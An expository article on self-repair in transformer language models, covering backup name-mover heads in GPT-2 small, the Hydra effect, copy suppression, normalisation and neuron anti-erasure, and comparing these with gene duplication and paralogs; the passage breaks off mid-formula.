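# Backup attention heads, self-repair and the comparison with gene duplication

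## Attention heads, ablation and duplicate genes: the background

When researchers switch off one component of a trained language model, the remaining components often partly compensate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such models work internally, call this self-repair. Geneticists have known of a similar-looking effect for decades. An organism can lose a gene with little harm because a second, similar gene still performs the same function, usually because a copying error long ago duplicated a single gene. Whether the two cases are alike in more than appearance depends on details from both fields.

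### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Almost all current models use the transformer architecture, which turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

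The components that add to the stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a weight for each position, mixes the information stored there in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. One part of the head's parameters determines the weights, and a separate part determines what information is moved. The heads in a layer run in parallel and don't affect each other. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe MLP layers as the place where the more abstract processing happens. They also find them harder to interpret than attention,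 because the network spreads many concepts over a limited number of neurons.

The residual stream is a sum, which matters for self-repair. It lets researchers estimate how much each component contributed to the final result. Information also stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 10 can read what a head in layer 9 wrote. Changing the earlier head may therefore change the later head's output.

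After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (the normalisation step) and converts it into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little. Researchers therefore often report a logit difference, which is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a specific wrong one.

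The usual example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences containing two names. In one, Mary and John go to a store and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the other name by 3.56 on average, which means odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability was only 49%, because the model also gives some probability to words that are neither name. The logit difference compares only the two names.

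Wang and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind this behaviour. A circuit is the part of a model responsible for a given behaviour, represented as a subgraph with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues required a circuit to do the task as well as the whole model does, to include every component the model uses for the task, and to include nothing else. Self-repair complicates the second requirement, completeness, because some of the 26 heads copy the name only when the name movers are removed.

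### Switching off a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value while the model runs, and seeing what changes. The model's weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues call this a "knockout", a term from genetics. The replacement value matters a good deal, and there are three common choices.

Zero ablation, the simplest option, sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary number, and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant background, which zero ablation also removes. They found the results noisy and switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Their reference set kept the sentence templates but put three unrelated names in them, so the average still carried the information that a name belongs in this place, but not which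 name. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, take that text from the pretraining data, so it usually has nothing to do with the prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that any of these replacements can do. The first is deletion, the loss of information the component carried about the input. The second, which they call spoofing, happens when the new value carries wrong information. Later layers may then process the text as though it were a different text, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To estimate how much damage comes from spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component,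 this constant did 33.0% of the damage done by mean ablation, 17.7% of that done by resample ablation and 11.1% of that done by zero ablation. Because all four methods erase the same information about the input, most of the damage measured with the standard methods on this task comes from the replacement value, and a researcher who treats all of it as a measure of the component's importance will overestimate that importance.

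*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats each ablation as a dose, measured on a scale where +1 is the intact model, 0 is neutral and −1 is full reversal. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 when the model reads a true statement and 1 when it reads the matching false one. Setting the neuron to 2, the neutral value, removes the signal, and setting it to 1 reverses the signal. Setting it to 0 sounds like plain removal, but it goes past reversal to −2 on the scale and gives later layers a stronger "false" signal than the false statement would have. Mean ablation is near neutral on average, though not for every pair of statements, and the dose from resample ablation depends on the borrowed text. Two studies that both "removed" a component may therefore have changed the network in rather different ways, which could explain some of the disagreement about how much compensation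 follows.

### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses causal inference to define two effects of an ablation, and compensation appears as a difference between them. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change when later components can respond to the ablation.

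Suppose the logit of the correct word is 5, with one head contributing 2 and everything else contributing 3. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit to 3. Instead, it falls only to 4.5.

| Contribution to the logit | Intact model | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The other components have supplied 1.5 units that they did not supply before. Rushing and Nanda turn this into a formula:

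self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

With the numbers above, that is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. This assumes that the replacement output adds almost nothing to the right word's logit, which is reasonable when the output comes from an unrelated text. If the logit had fallen by 3, the result would have been −1. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage rather than repair, because later components performed worse without the head's output.

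One would naively expect removing a head to reduce performance by at least the head's direct effect on the output, since the head can also feed later components. But in a model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that removing an attention layer usually did less damage than its direct effect would predict. This held for most prompts and most layers. Later attention layers contributed more after an earlier one was removed, which they called the Hydra effect. Removing a head can also do more damage than its direct effect would predict. The heads that detect the repeated "John" act almost entirely through other heads, so measuring only their direct effect would make them look useless.

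Different mechanisms could produce the figure of 1.5. A later head might have raised its contribution by 1.5. A component that had been pushing the logit down by 1.5 might have stopped. Or the final normalisation might have scaled everything else up by half, from 3 to 4.5, without any component changing its output. Only the first fits the everyday idea of a backup that steps in.

### Genes, knockouts and paralogs

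A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most genes carry the instructions for a particular protein. Gene expression is how a cell turns those instructions into a working product. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's glossary entry *Gene Expression* (2026) compares it to both an on/off switch and a volume control, because cells regulate whether they make a product and how much of it they make. The institute's entry *Knockout* (2026) describes the experiment that corresponds to ablation, in which scientists inactivate or remove a gene and study the resulting organism to try to learn what the gene does. Genomes can gain genes through duplication. For example, two chromosomes may line up badly and exchange unequal lengths of DNA, leaving one with two copies of a gene and the other with none. The two copies start out interchangeable, and then each collects its own mutations. Genes in one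 genome that descend from a single gene in this way are called paralogs. *Paralog Explorer*, a 2022 paper on a database of such genes, gives an estimate that 70.5% of human genes have at least one paralog. Many paralogs have changed so much that they no longer do the same job, so a gene with a paralog does not necessarily have a backup.

A knockout organism, or at least a line of knockout cells, goes on living without the gene and has time to adjust, whereas an ablation lasts for a single run of a network whose weights do not change. Any compensation for an ablation must therefore already be possible with those weights.

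### Three claims in one comparison

To liken backup heads to duplicate genes is to make up to three claims, and they need different evidence.

The *masking* claim is that the presence of one part hides the loss of another. Experimenters test it by removing each part alone and then both together. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the pattern to look for in attention heads. When two components are redundant, removing either one has little effect, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both has a large effect. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* (2025) describes the same pattern in cancer cells, which can often lose either member of a pair of paralogs with little harm but die when they lose both. The masking claim concerns only how the parts work now, not where they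 came from.

The *copying* claim is that the two parts are alike because one was copied from the other. For paralogs this is true by definition. For heads, someone would have to identify an event in training that put one head's structure into another. A shared function doesn't prove that this happened, since even in biology some genes do similar work although they have unrelated sequences and separate origins. *Degeneracy* (2009), a review of robustness in biological systems, makes a related distinction between redundancy, where identical parts do identical work, and degeneracy, where the functions of parts overlap in some conditions and differ in others. Two degenerate parts can mask each other's loss without either being a copy of the other.

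The even stronger *lineage* claim is that a function persists through its copies, as a family persists through its descendants while the individuals die. This requires copying, and the copies must pass on their structure in turn, as replicators do. An ablation experiment tests one network at one moment, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Why it matters which claims hold

If engineers trace an unwanted behaviour to a few heads and delete them, the behaviour may largely remain. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, which do most of the name copying in the intact model. The logit difference between the names changed by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. If name copying had been the unwanted behaviour, deleting these heads would have left about nine tenths of the margin. An engineer might also wrongly conclude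 that the three heads were never important, which is the inference McGrath and colleagues warn against.

Inspecting the intact model more closely may not reveal a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on every measure they consider in the intact model: its activation, the sensitivity of the output to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. The difference appears only after the primary heads are ablated.

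How to search for the backups depends on which claims are true. Geneticists find paralogs by comparing sequences, because copies resemble each other. If backup heads were copies, comparing weights would be a sensible way to find them. If only the claim about masking is true, a backup may look nothing like the head it covers for, and comparing weights could miss it. And if functions persisted in networks as lineages do, a single remaining copy might be enough for the behaviour to spread again once training resumed.

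## What happens when a head or layer is removed

Wang and colleagues came across backup heads while checking their own work. They wanted to know which heads produce the final "Mary" in the Mary-and-John sentences, so they used a method they call path patching. For each head in GPT-2 small, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with the one it would have made if the sentence had contained three random names. They left routes through other heads unchanged and recorded the change in the logit difference.

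Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers.

The first three heads do copy names. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also computed what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

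Most jobs in the circuit were done by several heads, so the search might have missed some name movers. To check, Wang and colleagues removed all three known name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads removed, the largest direct effects came from heads that had barely mattered before.

### Eight backups that do different things

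Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. They chose the heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% after the knockout. They call this threshold arbitrary but say the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

The label describes what the heads do after the knockout. Before it, they are a mixed group:

| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model |
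|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like the name movers: attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and copies that |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

Only the first four fit the everyday idea of a spare. Head 11.2 mostly promotes the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 in two ways, as copying the second "John" and as writing against that name. They say they did not thoroughly investigate the variety among these heads. Fresh duplicates of a name mover would look more uniform, but duplicate genes also diverge over time, so we can't infer the heads' origin from their variety.

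The list of eight is probably also incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the whole model, then comparing the two logit differences. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, the two should stay close. The two did stay close for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when Wang and colleagues searched deliberately for bad cases, they found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. So even with its backups included, the circuit doesn't predict what the model will do under every removal.

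### Why one study found 5% and another 11%

Gong and colleagues removed the same three heads from the same model and measured a drop of 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. The two experiments differ in more than one way.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for each head's output | Its average on sentences with three unrelated names | Zero |
| Sentences | 15 templates, each with the names in both orders | One template, 96 prompts in each of four runs |
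| Logit difference, intact | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Drop | About 0.18 (5%) | 0.28 (11%) |

The values already differ by one logit before anything is removed. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the sentences. The same loss is also a larger percentage of a smaller starting value.

Zero ablation should also do more damage, because it removes the constant background that the averages preserve. Neither study reports the drop when only the replacement changes and the sentences stay the same, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes.

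Both drops are tiny compared with what the three heads had been supplying. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads added directly to the margin between the names, before and after the removal:

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
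| Measured margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The parts of the model that are not attention heads account for the small remainder.) If nothing else had changed, the loss of 2.52 would have left a margin of almost zero. The eight backups made up for 1.11 of this loss. The other 133 heads made up for slightly more, 1.17, although none of them is labeled a backup.

That larger group includes the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had already found that both opposed the answer less after the knockout, and that head 10.7 even began to support it. So a good part of the recovery may come from heads that oppose the answer less, which the name "backup" doesn't describe.

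In the intact model, backup head 10.6 already attends to the right name with a weight of 0.29, but adds only 0.07 to the margin. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen head stays near zero. The increase replaces only about a twentieth of what the name movers supplied, and the recovery is spread over many heads.

A head's contribution can rise without the model depending on the rise, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, perhaps because other components made up for part of this loss too.

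The backups also respond gradually. With all three name movers in place, ablating a backup removes 0.05 of the margin on average. This loss rises to 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 with one, two and three name movers gone, while the loss from ablating random heads stays between 0.01 and 0.02. Weakening the name movers by a quarter at a time gives the same steady rise. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, where the net response of the backups grew as ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time.

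### Removing a whole layer

McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall, a broader task than copying a name, in a larger model than GPT-2 small. Their model, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each of their 1,209 prompts stops just before a fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. They applied resample ablation to an entire attention layer at the last position, and repeated it with 15 different replacement prompts because single replacements gave noisy results. They measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit, rather than the gap between two names, so the percentages don't compare directly with those from GPT-2 small.

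In McGrath and colleagues' worked examples, the response was localised. After they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more, and the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the top token, now lowered it less. They call these examples largely anecdotal, and went on to ablate every layer on every prompt.

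For the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Restoration was incomplete on average at every layer past layer 13. The response was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. This figure measures how closely the compensation followed the loss, not how much of the loss was restored. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from the MLP layers, so the idea of one attention layer compensating for another fits the earlier layers better.

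By contrast, removing layers near the start did a lot of damage, although they added almost nothing directly to the output. When one of the last layers is removed, few layers come after it that could respond.

This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The effect therefore doesn't require dropout, though Wang and colleagues had suspected it might. The experiment provides less evidence about individual heads, since a rise in layer 20 could come from one head or many.

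### Removing parts together

Gong and colleagues also compared separate and joint removal for the name movers and their backups:

| Removed from GPT-2 small | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven heads | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the joint loss is no larger than the sum of the losses from removing each head alone. A researcher who tested only the name movers, or only the backups, would conclude that the heads are independent and matter little. The joint loss exceeds the sum only when both groups are removed, and it is then 1.9 times as large. Removing random sets of eleven heads caused a joint loss roughly equal to the sum, so the number of heads removed does not explain the excess. With both groups removed, the model still kept about half of its margin and got 71% of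 the sentences right.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) gives a more dramatic example from much smaller networks. Ye trained transformers with four layers of four heads to sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. Ye selected the components that ranked high by gradient (how strongly the error responds to small changes in a component's weights) but low by the damage from removing them. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

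The joint loss is 14 times the average loss from removing one component. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but it is fairer to compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. Ye counts 35 such heads across ten networks, three to four in each. If the joint test removed all of those in a network, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that.

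Ye's experiment has other limitations. Ye chose components partly because removing each one alone did little, so the small losses from single removals are expected. A single misplaced number also makes the whole list count as wrong, so accuracy can collapse when several minor faults combine, even if no component was covering for another. Unlike Gong and colleagues, Ye did not remove random sets of the same size for comparison.

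The ten networks had the same design and were trained on the same task, but they also apparently differed a great deal in how much their parts overlapped. In one, removing the components together cut accuracy from 73% to zero, although removing them one at a time had slightly improved it on average. This result is hard to explain without some kind of redundancy. In another, removing them together lowered accuracy by 14 points, less than twice the average loss of 9 points from removing just one.

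### A search that found almost no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backup and found almost none. They studied how models tell whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing, such as "storm". In GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they compared the average logit of several hundred nouns for people with that of several hundred nouns for things.

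Their circuits consist of connections between components. Each circuit is scored by how much of the contrast between the two sentences it restores, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The circuits needed about 2% of the connections in one model and between 7% and 13% in the others to reach 0.85. Far fewer connections were essential, since ablating the 20 top-ranked ones cut the score to between 0.01 and 0.06 in all four models. The most damaging alternative set of 20 left it at 0.58.

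They then removed the circuit and searched again in what remained. If a compact backup existed, the second search should have found it. The best replacement scored 0.0004 after they removed the whole circuit, and the best scores were between 0.02 and 0.06 after they removed only the top 20 connections.

Punzo and colleagues note that a backup could still exist if it is spread over many connections, or if it is detectable only with a different measure or different sentences. Their intervention was also harsh, because it gave each removed connection the value it has for the other sentence instead of silencing it. A backup would have had to outweigh evidence for the wrong answer as well as make up for the missing evidence.

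Which connections are cut probably matters too. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, early in the processing of the verb. Any later component that could compensate may depend on the same information, and would lose it too. The name movers are at the end of their circuit, so when they are removed, the earlier heads still work and the backups can use their output.

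Results from the name circuit support this too. Gong and colleagues also removed the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, which reduced the margin by 1.31. Removing the induction heads, which help to detect the repetition, reduced it by 1.34. Both reductions are more than four times the 0.28 from removing the name movers, even though the name movers write the answer.

### How general the effect is

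Partial compensation also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports it in models from the Pythia, OPT and Llama families. The experiments removed different amounts in each family, so they don't show which one compensates most.

Gong and colleagues tested eight more models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads (which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time) along with ten other heads that became more important once those four were gone. In every model, this did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the four with ten random heads. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because the damage includes whatever the ten heads contribute in the intact model, and because removing the next-strongest induction heads did more damage in three of the eight models.

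The effect therefore seems common across models, but it doesn't protect every function or every part. GPT-2 small compensates for the loss of its name mover heads, but a search for a compact animacy backup in the same model found almost nothing. The best-documented cases involve attention heads and layers in the middle or later part of a network that add directly to the output and have other components after or beside them that can respond. Parts that supply information to everything downstream look much harder to replace. The evidence for this pattern comes from only a handful of tasks, and a direct test would have to remove early and late parts of the same circuit, with the same method, across many tasks.

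## How the remaining components make up the loss

After an ablation, later heads and MLP layers receive a different residual stream, so they produce different outputs with the same weights. Compensation within a single run can only come from these changed outputs or from the final normalisation step, which also depends on the stream. This doesn't require any component to detect that another is missing.

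Researchers have found four ways in which the right answer can regain part of its score:

- Heads that normally lower the score lower it less.
- Other heads that support the answer add more.
- The final normalisation scales up everything that remains.
- Neurons in later MLP layers stop cancelling what the ablated head wrote.

### Suppression that weakens

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, asked what head 10.7 of GPT-2 small does on ordinary web text. In the Mary-and-John sentences, it is one of the two heads that lower the score of the right name, which makes it look harmful. On web text, its main effect is useful, and it comes about in three steps:

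1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the place where that token appeared.
3. The head lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression, and they found it in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, when the stream predicts a single token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it still reproduced 76.9% of its effect on the model's output. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), a later reproduction study, examined prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned and found that heads favouring the true fact also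 seem to work through general copy suppression.

Self-repair follows from these steps. In the name sentences, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream, and the two negative heads then lower the prediction of "Mary". Without the name movers, the stream predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and lower its prediction less. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution changed, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

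The same mechanism lets one suppressor compensate for another. When head 10.7 lowers a token, it leaves a weaker prediction for head 11.10 to act on. If researchers ablate 10.7, head 11.10 suppresses more. In the name sentences this works against the right answer, so self-repair doesn't always improve a model's answers and can also restore its normal suppression of a token.

Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall. McDougall and colleagues don't know why heads like this one form in training. They suggest that the heads may curb overconfidence or crude copying by earlier layers, and neither explanation involves protection against damage.

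### Heads that add more

Backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way from negative heads, as McDougall and colleagues found by comparing their weights:

| Type of head | Response when name movers write a name | Effect of attending to a name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its score |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its score |

In the intact model, the name movers therefore suppress the backups. When researchers remove the name movers, the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it more. This explains how a backup head can matter little before the removal and more after it, even though its weights don't change.

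It is less clear which part of the name movers' output suppresses the backups. McDougall and colleagues tested the part that predicts "Mary", which the final step of the model converts into that name's logit. When they removed only this part from what the later heads use to direct their attention, the contributions of most backups hardly changed. Some other part of the name movers' output must matter more, but they did not identify it.

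Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Suppose several heads can move a name. An earlier component writes a signal that a name is needed, and the first of these heads to read the signal moves the name. That head may also write a signal that the name has been moved, which would stop later heads from doing the same. Without that head, the original signal remains in the residual stream and a later head can respond to it.

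Some evidence fits this account. On more general text, the backups sometimes move names even in the intact model, so "backup" describes their role in one kind of sentence better than it describes the heads in general. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. Some heads also respond to their own output. When the researchers tripled the output of a head in GPT-2 medium and added it to the stream that the head reads, the head's direct effect fell.

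But they report anecdotally that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be subject to self-repair. The hypothesis may apply only to functions that several layers can perform.

### A smaller stream, scaled up

The name sentences are a narrow test, so Rushing and Nanda also used ordinary text. They resample-ablated one head at a time and recorded the logit of the token that actually came next. For the smaller models, they used a million tokens of The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. Most heads matter only occasionally, so for most analyses they kept only the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect.

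Many heads in the later layers showed partial self-repair. Surprisingly, these included heads in the last layer of Pythia models. In these models, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation follows a last-layer head.

Normalisation divides the stream by a factor, S, that is proportional to its length as a vector. Components often write in similar directions, especially when several of them predict the same token. Removing one therefore tends to shorten the stream. The factor falls from S to a smaller value S′, and the model divides everything that remains by less. For a head with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive:

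change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 1 and S/S′ is 1.02. The formula gives 0.20 − 1.02 = −0.82, so the logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1, although no other component has changed its output.

How often this happens depends on the ablation method. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it. Part of the self-repair measured in a study can therefore come from the ablation method.

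Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. The restored share becomes enormous on tokens where the head's direct effect is close to zero, so they capped each token's share between 0 and 100% before averaging. They recommend treating the estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a measurement. In one place they also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

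Normalisation explains only a small part of the backup heads' growth in importance. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backups in GPT-2 small with the normalisation factors fixed at their values in the intact model. The known backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the growth of other heads mostly disappeared.

### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues had found that later MLP layers lower the top token's score less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect to individual neurons and call it anti-erasure. In their example, a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If ablating the head also turns off the neuron, the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair, although the neuron has only stopped cancelling the head's contribution, which is now gone. Anti-erasure works much like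 the release of copy suppression, with neurons in place of heads.

Researchers ablated an attention head just before the final MLP layer in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where that layer compensated most. On these tokens, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and it lowered that score less after the ablation.

A few neurons can contribute a lot to the compensation, but which ones do so varies from text to text. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled out. An engineer who wanted to disable this form of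 compensation would not find one fixed group of neurons to remove.

The overall amount of self-repair is just as uneven. Two heads in Pythia-410M show clear compensation on average, but the amount on individual tokens ranges from almost none to more than the whole direct effect, in which case the model does better without the head. For some other heads, the direct effect hardly predicts the effect of ablating them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

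### Adding up the contributions

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues give an equation that divides the compensation in the name task by source:

H = D − R − B − N

The deficit, D, is what the removed heads contributed directly to the logit difference before they were removed. R is the release of copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. The harm, H, is how far the logit difference actually falls. The equation is true by definition because N is whatever change the other terms don't account for. It shows where compensation comes from, but not why a component responds.

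Gupta and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, leaving the copy-suppression heads in place:

| Source of compensation | Logits |
|---|---|
| Release of copy suppression (R) | 0.32 |
| Net response of other heads and MLP layers (B) | 0.51 |
| Final normalisation (N), by subtraction | 0.14 |
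| Total | 0.97 |

The copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41 in the intact model, so they released nearly four fifths of their suppression and had little more to release. When the researchers removed twenty heads or more, the response of the other components was at least twice as large as the release.

The 0.51 for B includes the effects of backup heads, but also those of surviving retrieval heads, neurons that stop erasing, and components that make the loss worse.

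### Why larger models restore less

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits, because removing the same number of heads would have damaged each model by a different amount. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest restored only about 0.12, leaving 0.38 of the deficit.

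A separate test on new prompts, with deficits of around 0.8 logits, shows that the sources of compensation also differ between models:

| Model | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Other components (B) | Normalisation (N) | Harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
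| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

(Negative harm means that the right name's lead grew.) The three smaller models made up the whole loss, but in different ways. In Pythia-410M, the recovery came mainly from the release of suppression. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, almost all of it came from other components, and in Pythia-1B a single head supplied most of it. Compensation dropped sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The study has only one trained model of each size, so some of these differences may be due to chance in a particular training run.

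The larger models still have heads that compensate. In Pythia-12B, the net response of the other attention heads was only 0.07 logits, but the harm rose by 0.30 when the researchers held the 34 main responders at their outputs from the intact model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may change in the opposite direction and cancel part of the benefit, but they have not tested this.

The decline with size also appears in the OPT models, though all of these results come from the name task. McGrath and colleagues found roughly 70% restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, but they removed whole attention layers and used prompts about facts, so the results don't conflict. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model will compensate.

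Release may decline because the larger models have less suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues converted the stream after each layer into logits, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the other name rises above its final value partway through and then falls, which they call an overshoot. In the two largest models, the lead is greatest at the end. Copy suppression may correct the overshoot, so a model that overshoots less would need less suppression. Suppression in the intact model is about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M and 0.2 in Pythia-12B.

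Training checkpoints from four of the models fit this idea. Suppression broadly followed the overshoot, with both growing in some periods, levelling off or declining in others, and sometimes remaining weak. This is only a correlation, since nobody changed the overshoot during training to see whether suppression would follow. The overshoot also depends on how it is measured, and it disappeared from the average curves when researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens.

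### Are backups recruited or released?

Ahmad and colleagues dispute Rushing and Nanda's claim that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the responding components are already active in the intact model, mostly counteracting the component that the researchers remove, whereas backups are usually described as doing little until an ablation recruits them. On their account, an ablation would only release an existing opposition.

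A single ablation can't distinguish the two views, because it gives only one measurement before and one after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge statements as true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

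They set the core to a series of doses on the scale described earlier, from +1 (the intact signal) through 0 to −1 (the opposite signal). At each dose they measured how much a later unit, usually a single neuron, contributed to the verdict. They did this by giving the unit the activation it would have on the partner statement and recording the change in the verdict. Their proposed law is a straight line:

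E(dose) = own + γ × dose

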